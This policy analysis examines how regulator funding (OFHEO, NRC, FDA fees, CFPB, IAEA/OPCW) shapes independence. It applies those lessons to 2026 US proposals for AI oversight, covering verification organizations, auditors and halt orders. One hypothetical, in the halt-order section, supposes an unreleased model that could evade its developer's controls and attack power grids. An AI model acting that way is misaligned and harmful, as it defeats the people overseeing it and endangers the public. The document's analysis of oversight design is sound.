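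Congress can also weaken an agency without cutting its total budget. National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions* reports that Senate appropriators wanted to reserve 60 percent of OFHEO's budget for licensed auditors and their support. This might help during an accounting scandal, but OFHEO objected that it could harm its other work.

The attack on the budget failed. Leaders of both parties on the House committee that oversaw the companies asked for more money for OFHEO because its investigation had already found serious irregularities (CU Times' *Oxley, Frank Support Higher Funding Levels for OFHEO* (2004)). The inspector general's report criticized OFHEO's leaders, but Congress approved the agency's full request of $59.2 million for 2005, according to Asset Securitization Report's *OFHEO in the Hot Seat*. That was almost four times Alvarez's budget.

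OFHEO finished its investigation in May 2006 and estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. It negotiated a $400 million fine and stopped the company from adding to the mortgages it held, which were a major source of its income. Freddie Mac agreed to a similar limit two months later. In the summer of 2007 both companies, supported by members of Congress, pressed OFHEO to lift the limits, and it refused. Lockhart, who led OFHEO at the time, believes the limits prevented tens of billions of dollars in losses. He was defending his own agency's decisions, but OFHEO did limit the mortgage holdings of two powerful companies even though Congress could have punished it for doing so.

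The companies' influence over the law did more damage than their influence over the budget. The 1992 act let them borrow up to about 100 times their capital, and OFHEO could not change the formula that set this limit. Lockhart quotes an email in which Fannie Mae's chief operating officer recalled being able to "write, or have written rules that worked for us". OFHEO also lacked some powers that ordinary bank regulators have, such as the power to close an insolvent firm, and a larger budget would not have fixed any of these problems.

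Several bills in 2003 and 2004 would have ended Congress's annual vote on the regulator's income, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight*. Congress made the change in July 2008, 38 days before the government took control of both companies.

OFHEO could probably have hired sooner if its budget had not depended on an annual vote. Even under Lockhart, when money was less of a problem, spending freezes at the start of each budget year made it almost impossible to fill every post. But the regulator of the Federal Home Loan Banks never depended on such a vote, and Shear still saw little assurance that it would act decisively against a troubled bank.

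### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a similar arrangement. Since a 1990 law took effect, plant owners and other licensees have paid for most of its budget through annual fees and hourly charges for reviews and inspections. Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, and the NRC then sets its fees to recover most of it. Cutting that budget lowers the plant owners' bills, which gives them a financial reason to want a smaller regulator.

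Senator Pete Domenici chaired the subcommittee that handled the NRC's budget. In *A Brighter Tomorrow*, his 2004 book in favor of nuclear power, he wrote that in 1998 he told the NRC's chairman to expect a cut of about a third unless the agency changed how it treated the industry. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system that concentrated on the equipment most important to safety. Domenici credited his threat with making the agency a better regulator. The threat may have mattered less than he thought, since politicians like to take credit and the NRC had technical reasons to update its inspections. Still, a legislator had used the budget to demand that a safety regulator treat the industry differently, when the industry was already paying the regulator's costs.

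A few years later, in 2001, the NRC suspected cracks in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. They then agreed to let it run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to limit the owner's costs. The NRC's chairman disputed this, saying the staff had based the decision on safety. The delay did not increase the NRC's income, because Congress had already set its budget. If the inspector general was right, officials can hesitate to halt a company's business just because of the expense to the company, and changing who funds the regulator would not remove that reluctance.

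### The FDA's layoffs

In April 2025 the government began laying off about 3,500 FDA employees. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) reports that the layoffs spared drug reviewers but removed many of the administrative and policy staff who supported them. Through the layoffs and other departures, the FDA lost about half of the team that negotiated fee agreements with industry.

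The layoffs also threatened the prescription drug fees, which the FDA can keep only while public spending on drug review stays above a floor. Its other medical fee programs have similar rules. Many employees' salaries come partly from fees and partly from public money, so laying them off brings public spending closer to the floor.

Some programs were much closer to the floor than others. This table gives Gaffney's figures for fiscal year 2024, before the layoffs. The last column shows how far public spending could have fallen before reaching the floor.

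| Fee program | Floor (millions) | Public money committed (millions) | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | $278.5 | $395.0 | 29% |
| Medical devices | $240.9 | $280.0 | 14% |
| Generic drugs | $127.7 | $149.6 | 15% |
| Biosimilars (close copies of biologics) | $25.9 | $35.8 | 28% |
| Over-the-counter drugs | $12.9 | $38.2 | 66% |

Congress created the floor so that it would not be tempted to make industry pay for everything. In 2025 the risk of falling below the floor came from the executive branch, which could shrink the FDA's public spending by removing staff and limiting new hires to one for every four who left. Former officials told Gaffney that there had been worries about the floor in three of the programs even before the layoffs. The prescription drug program's spending stayed well above the floor in 2025, but employees deciding that April whether to leave could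 not have known that it would.

Drug companies then learned that their fees had helped pay for the layoffs. At a meeting on February 19, 2026, they asked why the fee program's payroll costs had risen in a year of staff cuts. According to FDA minutes, the agency attributed the rise to severance pay, payouts for unused leave, earlier hiring and a large pay raise in 2024. Some former employees would keep receiving severance until July 2026.

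Five days later the companies argued that the law did not allow the FDA to spend their fees on severance. The agency disagreed, according to its minutes (FDA, 2026). It said it had to pay the severance and had split the cost between fees and public money in the same way as the employees' salaries. It added that the layoffs would allow lower fees in future, so the companies would gain overall. The companies' representatives replied that they had not asked for the layoffs. They said they had supported a new way of managing the program's reserves because the FDA had assured them the money would go towards hiring, and they now wanted stricter controls on how it used the fees.

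The companies' objections suggest that those who pay for a regulator sometimes defend it. A company that needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug loses money when nobody is available to review its application, so it has good reason to object to layoffs. It has much less reason to defend the staff who look for dangers in drugs already on sale. An AI developer would likewise want enough officials to approve its next model promptly, but might welcome cuts to the team that investigates its existing models.

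The FDA has since come to rely more on industry fees. For fiscal year 2026, the government proposed cutting the agency's public money by 11.4 percent and raising fees by 4 percent. National Law Review's *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026) reports that fees covered nearly 51 percent of the FDA's spending under the budget that Congress passed, a record. The request for 2027 would raise fees by another 7.7 percent, partly through a new charge on foreign food facilities.

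Danny Finley's Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that this system exposes the FDA to influence from both industry and politicians. It cites the approval of Elevidys, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, as an example of industry influence. The drug's main trial failed to meet its goal, and FDA reviewers found no satisfactory evidence that it worked for all ages, but a senior official overruled them and approved it. The agency restricted its use after two teenagers died of liver failure. As with aducanumab, other explanations for the approval fit just as well.

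Finley's argument about politics is stronger. The president controls the FDA whoever pays for it, and the industry's money did not prevent the layoffs. But Finley does not show that fees made the agency any more vulnerable. The government's 2027 request would increase the FDA's total budget by $232 million while cutting $5 billion from the National Institutes of Health, which depends on public money. Congress had rejected the cuts proposed for the Institutes the year before, though, so a legislature's annual vote can protect an agency from a president as well as threaten it.

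### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it tried to avoid an annual vote on the bureau's funding. The CFPB protects people who use financial products such as mortgages and student loans. Each year its director can ask the Federal Reserve for whatever is "reasonably necessary" to do its work, up to a limit that rises with inflation. The companies the CFPB supervises pay nothing towards its budget.

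Trade associations representing payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was unconstitutional, because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only under "appropriations made by law". A federal appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). The majority held that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a particular source for a particular purpose, and that it doesn't need an exact amount or an end date. The first Congress had let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves from the money they collected.

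The lenders warned that this reasoning would let Congress give any civilian agency the same freedom, but the majority was not troubled by that. Congress could therefore probably fund an AI regulator the same way, without relying on developers or an annual vote.

The ruling meant that the CFPB would not lose its funding if Congress failed to act, but Congress could still cut the funding by passing a law. In July 2025 Congress lowered the limit on the CFPB's funding by 43 percent, from $785.4 million to $446 million, as National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns staff of upcoming layoffs due to GOP funding cuts* reports. The cut was part of a large tax and spending bill, so members of Congress who wanted to prevent it would have had to get the bill changed or oppose all of it.

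The CFPB's own leadership was a bigger threat. Its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, declined to ask the Federal Reserve for more money. The law allows the CFPB to draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Justice Department (2025) advised in November that "earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money, so on this reading the CFPB could draw nothing from it and would have to ask Congress for funding.

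On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant all of the Federal Reserve's income. If the Fed took in $100 and spent $110, its earnings would be $100 under her reading and zero under the Justice Department's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argued that her interpretation created a new constitutional problem. Ten days after the ruling, Vought requested $145 million from the Fed for the next three months, though he still disagreed with the ruling (Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Seeks $145 Million From Fed Following Court Order* (2026)).

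In a separate case brought by more than 20 state attorneys general, a federal court in Oregon held in September 2026 that refusing to request the money was unlawful and violated the constitutional separation of powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). The ruling required the new acting director, Mark Paoletta, to request what the CFPB needed. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The government could still appeal (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*).

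The CFPB kept its funding but did much less work. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the agency had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before the change. Almost 40 percent of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. The CFPB told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority.

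The CFPB's own leaders wanted to cut it further. A 2026 staffing plan would have left 50 people in the enforcement division, which had 254 authorized posts the year before. The plan linked the layoffs both to the lower funding limit and to the leaders' "discretionary priorities". An appeals court would not allow the layoffs until a lower court had reviewed them (Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). In July, Vought told a House panel that the CFPB should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to restrict its funding and powers further (Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*).

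It is hard to say how much the smaller budget contributed to the decline in enforcement. Less money would explain some of the missing staff, but hardly why the CFPB abandoned more than half of the cases it had already started. Its leaders had decided that those cases didn't match their priorities, and they could have made the same decision with a larger budget.

### Inspectors paid by governments

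The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for chemical weapons. Most of the money for their inspections comes from assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments based mainly on the size of each member's economy. The members set the budget together, and no country can legally cut its own share because it dislikes an inspection.

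Countries can pay late, though, and neither organization can seize the money. A country that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote, but until then it faces little penalty for leaving the inspectors short of cash. The United States, which pays over a fifth of each budget, has often paid late in the year because its own budget year starts in October. In 1982 it also withheld money deliberately. It walked out of the IAEA's annual conference after other members rejected Israel's credentials, and did not resume payments until the following year.

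Member states have also kept budgets tight without singling anyone out. From the mid-1980s until 2003, they allowed the IAEA's regular budget almost no growth after inflation, although its inspectors had more and more nuclear material to check.

The OPCW was short of money in 2001 and 2002 and cut back its inspections. Countries with chemical weapons had to reimburse it for inspections on top of paying their ordinary contributions, and some of these reimbursements arrived late too. In early 2002, the United States demanded the resignation of the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, whom members had unanimously reappointed two years earlier. It accused him of mismanaging the organization's finances and being confrontational. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, since OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for an invasion.

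American diplomats suggested that their country might stop paying if Bustani stayed as director-general of the OPCW. The United States supplied 22 percent of the organization's budget, and the OPCW, already in financial trouble, might have collapsed without it. In April 2002, members voted by 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani, with 43 abstentions. The following year, an international labor tribunal found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the independence of international officials would mean little if governments could remove them at will. It awarded Bustani damages, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

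The IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, survived a similar dispute with the United States. In March 2003, he told the UN Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium were fakes and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States opposed a third term for him in 2005, but few other countries joined it, and the IAEA's board reappointed him. The United States paid about the same share of the budget at the IAEA as at the OPCW, so the size of its contribution cannot explain the different outcomes. The IAEA was older and in better financial health, and by 2005 the invasion of Iraq had shown that ElBaradei was right.

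### Which protections held

The legal protections for funding held up fairly well. The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding, and judges later ordered the bureau's leaders to request the money. The FDA's prescription drug program stayed above its funding floor. But lawsuits take time. The Oregon court took about nine months to decide, and examiners who leave in the meantime may not come back.

Industry funding did not protect regulators from politicians. OFHEO and the NRC cost taxpayers little or nothing, but Congress could still threaten their budgets, and the companies that paid them stood to save money from any cut. To free a regulator from political pressure, the law has to limit the legislature's control over the regulator's spending as well as specify a source of income. Thomas's minimum levy would do this, at least until Congress changed the law.

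The people in charge had the weakest protection. The OPCW's members removed its director-general, and a president who wanted a smaller CFPB could appoint someone who agreed to run it. In June 2025 the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended, even though nuclear plants paid for most of the agency's budget. This supports Thomas's point about presidential dismissals, but the public agency that approved an industry body's halt orders would face the same danger.

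Support from other politicians protected regulators at least as well as any funding formula. OFHEO got its full budget in 2004 because leaders of both parties wanted its investigation to continue, and ElBaradei kept his job because most of the IAEA's board backed him. Such support is easier to find after a regulator has uncovered fraud or proved to be right. An AI regulator that halted a dangerous model in time might have no disaster to cite as evidence of the danger when legislators next voted on its budget.

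These cases are better evidence of whether regulators can keep their money and staff than of whether budget threats change their decisions. They are also unusual, because regulators that nobody attacked get little attention. The records of the CFPB and OFHEO don't support the idea that public money makes a regulator independent or that an annual vote on its budget makes it timid. The CFPB's enforcement cases collapsed after a change of leadership, and OFHEO imposed its toughest limits while Congress still controlled its budget.

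## How the American AI proposals of 2026 would pay for oversight

In June 2026, members of Congress circulated a plan that included a budget for AI oversight but, according to its official summary, no emergency power to halt a model. The bill that grew out of it in July included that power and dropped the budget. By early December, Congress had passed neither and had three newer bills to consider. By then, the White House had made a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Anthropic had been circulating its own draft.

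Several of these plans rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the government licenses to examine an AI developer's safety measures. With IVOs, the government needs to employ fewer testers. But if developers hire the IVOs, they are paying their own assessors.

### The June draft

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft that also covered education, jobs and cybersecurity. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, and large developers would have had to hire one. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let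 it charge fees to IVOs and large developers.

An authorization only sets out what Congress may later provide in its yearly spending laws, and Congress can provide less. The draft would therefore have left CAISI dependent on the annual vote that Thomas distrusts. The amount was modest, at about 6 percent of FINRA's 2025 revenue. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, it would pay for 100 engineers, with nothing left for computing. But the draft did let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary civil service scale allows, which Thomas had doubted Congress would let a regulator do.

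The summary gives neither the amount of the fees nor the basis for calculating them. The basis would affect how much CAISI's income depended on its own decisions. If CAISI collected a yearly fee from each licensed IVO, it would lose income whenever it revoked a license, much as the patent office lost income when it refused a patent. If the law fixed the total in advance and divided it among developers, as the FDA's fee law roughly does, CAISI would gain almost nothing from any one decision.

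The draft could also have given the industry a chance to bargain over CAISI's terms. Its ban on state laws that target AI development would have ended three years after enactment, at about the same time as CAISI's authorization. Developers would have wanted Congress to renew the ban just as CAISI was seeking to renew its funding, and Congress could have dealt with both in one bill.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

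On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's central part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Turning the draft into a bill took only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The bill omits the draft's $100 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system, but no clause provides or authorizes money for the job. Congress could still fund the office through the Commerce Department's yearly budget, but the bill specifies no amount.

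Apart from penalties, the government would collect only a registration fee from developers. Companies would pay it if they train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year they would file a form listing their addresses, main owners and contact people. The fee would cover only the cost of administering this registration. If that cost $500,000 a year and ten companies registered, the average fee would be $50,000.

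The fee could not pay anyone to test a model or prepare a halt order. The bill doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary spend it either. Developers would therefore have almost no financial influence over the office, which would depend on Congress for nearly all its money.

Developers would pay their examiners directly. Every company that has to register would also hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results.

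This prevents a developer from paying an auditor more for a favorable report, but the developer can still replace the auditor after an unfavorable one. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year whatever it finds. A harsh report doesn't reduce that year's fee, but if the developer then replaces the auditor, the auditor loses $8 million over the next four years. The bill sets no minimum term for auditors and does not restrict developers from replacing them.

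### Independence from the only customers

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an IVO as well as an auditor. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, including for models used only internally. Under the bill, the measures are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

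The IVO would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to get a report softened before officials see it.

The developer would choose a licensed IVO. The ban on pay that depends on results covers only the yearly auditor, and the bill has no clause about how IVOs are paid. It leaves conflicts of interest to rules that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get and keep a license.

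An IVO whose only customers are AI companies would have difficulty meeting that test. The rules could limit how much of its income comes from one developer, but the limit could not be very low because there are only a handful of very large developers. The rules could also ban IVOs from selling developers other services, which the Indian evidence on credit ratings supports. They probably could not have officials assign IVOs to developers, as researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, because the bill requires each developer to retain one.

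The main safeguard against the developer's money influencing an IVO is the risk of losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to put their concerns in writing. But officials might hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three IVOs existed, since the developers that relied on that IVO would struggle to find another.

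Victims of a disaster could hardly ever sue the IVO. They would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be immune. Without some protection, a small organization might refuse the work, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. Large settlements also did little to change the rating agencies' behavior, so immunity may remove less of a deterrent than it seems to. But licensing matters more when victims can rarely sue.

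The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Re-checking was routine in the Gujarat experiment, but it would be optional under the bill, and a poorly funded office might rarely do it.

Supporters hope that competition will improve the IVOs' work. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The history of credit ratings gives reason to doubt that competition will have this effect.

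GAO would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were from the industry. GAO has no developers as clients, so it is well placed to judge. But its first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, probably before IVOs had finished many assessments.

### From the developer's payment to a halt order

Suppose a developer's IVO concludes on March 1 that an unreleased model could evade the company's controls and attack power grids. If the IVO judges the danger imminent, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by March 4.

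The developer's money could already have influenced the outcome by then. The developer may have chosen this IVO because it seemed less likely to reach such a conclusion. The 72 hours also begin only when the IVO makes its determination. An IVO that is afraid of losing its client can put off that determination without lying about the model, by deciding that the evidence is ambiguous and running another month of tests.

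The Secretary could also order a halt based on evidence from outside the IVO. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours of learning about them and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. Members of the public, including a developer's employees, could report incidents as well. These reports are valuable because they don't pass through an IVO the developer has hired, although developers write most of them.

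The Secretary then decides whether to issue a provisional order, which can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. None of the developer's payments to its IVO go to the Secretary, so a reluctant Secretary would more likely be worried about the cost to the company, as the NRC's inspector general thought the agency was at Davis-Besse, or about the president, who can dismiss the Secretary.

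If the Secretary issues the order on March 4, it lasts until April 18 at the latest. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. The Secretary must show enough evidence for the order. To keep the model halted after April 18, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that explains the facts. If the department has published relevant test methods, its staff must apply them to the developer's case first.

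A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Halting a model for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The office's budget could matter as much here as the IVO's independence. A halt ends automatically unless the Secretary renews it, so a shortage of engineers and lawyers would favor the developer. The deadlines usefully stop the government from closing a business indefinitely on old evidence. But they also require the government to have enough skilled staff ready before an emergency begins, and the bill provides no money for that staff.

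A shortage of staff could stop the system from starting, because the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take them on. If the office had nobody to examine applications, it could not issue that first license.

Other agencies could not easily make up for a weak office. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would protect developers from improvised measures such as the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models, but it would also make one department's budget more important.

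### The bills of November and December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal oversight proposals that appeared towards the end of the year: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July bill, none would override stronger state laws.

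The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on IVOs to test models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

An approval requirement could increase the pressure on an IVO to write a favorable report. Under the July bill, a developer with a bad report could keep selling its model unless the Secretary intervened. If approval depended on the IVO's report, a developer would need a good one before it could earn anything from the model, just as a bank needed an AAA rating before it could sell most CDOs. Rules on who hires the IVO, how long it stays, and who checks its work would therefore be even more important under the MONITOR Act.

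The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by using government evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. They would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities.

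*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a bill that would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes". The announcement does not mention how Congress would pay for the outside evaluators.

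There is a good case for government testing when there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this argument about a different plan, which would have built a system of private assessors from scratch. It suggested that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent. But it warned that a requirement for CAISI to examine models would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to examine them.

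That warning also applies to the SAFE AI Act. If Congress required tests but paid for too few evaluators, finished models would wait in a queue. Developers would have a strong reason to offer to pay for more staff, as drug companies did in 1992. A bill that began with government evaluators could end up with user fees and deadlines, even if nobody planned it.

Working inside a company could also make evaluators sympathetic to it, whoever paid their salaries. Moving them regularly between developers would reduce this risk.

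Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months, while the Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately. So for more than a year, the Secretary might have to decide whether to stop a model without the evaluators best able to advise on it. Money for staff would be most useful at the start, before regular testing began.

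### Auditors without a law

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors without waiting for Congress, as part of a voluntary agreement with the White House. The agreement covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed in December to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

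Each company is therefore to hire its own auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it too. The commitments that the White House published include no government approval of that choice and no deadline for the audit. This is the issuer-pays model, and the auditor would not even need the license that an IVO would. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could look for another or, since the agreement is voluntary, stop having audits.

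The audits could still be useful. A company that wants to know whether its controls work has reason to hire a competent auditor, and the six companies will learn what such an audit requires. But if Congress later requires IVOs, developers will probably want to keep the auditors who already know their systems, and those auditors will have got the work by satisfying the companies they audit.

Advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had asked for more in a letter to Senate leaders about two weeks before the signing. They wanted binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits.

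Anthropic's draft bill would require less than the FRONTIER Act. Politico published it in October, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that evaluators would need no license. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

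Dropping the license would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, which would help while so few organizations can test the most capable models. But under the July bill, the threat of losing a license is an evaluator's strongest reason to risk offending its client. Without that threat, concern for reputation would be the main check on lenient evaluations, and it did not stop the rating agencies from inflating the grades of mortgage securities.

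### The proposals compared

In this table, "unclear" means that the published summaries and reports described above do not settle the point.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the regulator's budget | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Taxpayers, plus fees from IVOs and large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Congress, though control of the fees is unclear | No emergency power in the summary; courts could grant injunctions |
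| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | Developers pay for registration and their own examiners; no funding clause for the rest | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Congress, through the Commerce Department's budget | The Commerce Secretary |
| White House accord (September) | Presumably each company | Each company | No regulator | Nobody, under the published commitments |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Unclear | Unclear, but evaluators need no license | Unclear | A court, at the government's request |
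| SAFE AI Act draft (November) | Unclear | The government, using its own evaluators | Unclear | The Commerce Secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Unclear, but IVOs do the testing | Unclear | The government |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Unclear | Unclear, but IVOs do the testing | Unclear | The government, which must also approve releases |

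## Financing an authority that can stop its own payers

The FDA can rule against a drug company without risking much of its funding because it decides on one drug at a time and collects fees from many other companies. An AI regulator with the power to halt development might have only five payers. If it decided that a certain kind of training was too dangerous for anyone to do, it would stop all five at once, and no other company would be left to replace the lost fees.

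A halt would also cost each developer far more than its fees. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and pays the authority $80 million. If a halt cut its revenue by a tenth for six months, it would lose $2 billion, as much as it pays in fees over 25 years. To avoid that loss, it could sensibly spend much more on lawyers, lobbyists and job offers for officials than it pays the authority. No funding arrangement can prevent that, but a good one can keep the authority from losing its own income when it stops a developer.

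### A rule for when to halt

Suppose the authority is considering a six-month halt for all the leading developers. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that the halt would prevent, *H* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *C* the cost of the halt to society, including delayed medical research and lost business. An authority that cared only about the public would order the halt whenever *p* × *H* was greater than *C*. An authority that also cared about its own income would order it only if

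*p* × *H* > *C* + *w* × *R*

Here *R* is the income the authority would lose, and *w* is the weight it puts on that income. If *w* is 250, officials consider losing $1 of their budget as bad as $250 of harm to the public.

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest chance of catastrophe at which the authority would act. If *H* is $10 trillion and *C* is $100 billion, an authority with no income at stake acts once the chance exceeds 1 percent. If it would lose $200 million and *w* is 250, the right-hand side grows by $50 billion and the threshold rises to 1.5 percent. At a 1.4 percent chance, the authority would let developers carry on even though the expected harm of $140 billion exceeds the cost of the halt by $40 billion.

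These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows what *w* is. If it were 1, the threshold would rise to just 1.002 percent and the source of the money would hardly matter. Even a weight of 250 may be plausible, because officials would bear little of *H* or *C* themselves but would feel the loss of half a year's budget at once, in layoffs. An official who counted public harm at a hundredth of its true size and the agency's losses at two and a half times their true size would behave as if *w* were 250.

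The weight *w* probably also depends on how secure the agency's finances are. Frakes and Wasserman found that the US patent office favored profitable applications mainly when it was short of money. If a halt authority behaved similarly, *w* would rise when the authority was short of money.

Officials wouldn't have to do this calculation consciously. An official who dreads the layoffs may find the evidence less convincing, and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 percent when a colleague with a secure budget would put it at 1.2 percent. The rule also leaves out other reasons for hesitating, such as the NRC's reluctance to impose costs on a company, which its inspector general saw at Davis-Besse.

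### What a halt would do to a $400 million budget

Suppose the authority spends $400 million a year. It raises half by reviewing 20 models at $10 million each and half from annual fees of $40 million from each of five developers. During a six-month halt, developers submit no new models, so the authority loses $100 million from ten missed reviews. If the halt also suspends the annual fees, the authority loses another $100 million.

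During a halt, a levy on revenue would lose less income than a levy on computing, because developers could keep selling their existing models. If their revenue fell by a tenth for half a year, a levy that normally raised $400 million a year would raise $20 million less. If training made up half of all spending on computing and stopped for six months, a levy on computing would lose a quarter of its yearly income. If the law fixed the total charge in advance, a halt would not reduce the authority's income.

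| What the $400 million comes from | Income lost in a six-month halt | Chance of catastrophe needed for a halt, if *w* is 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and annual fees, with annual fees still due | $100 million | 1.25% |
| Reviews and annual fees, with both lapsing | $200 million | 1.5% |
| A share of developers' revenue | $20 million | 1.05% |
| A share of spending on computing | $100 million | 1.25% |
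| A total fixed in advance | $0 | 1% |

The authority's costs would not fall with its income, because during a halt its staff would still have to check that nobody was training models in secret, test the developers' proposed fixes, and defend the halt in court.

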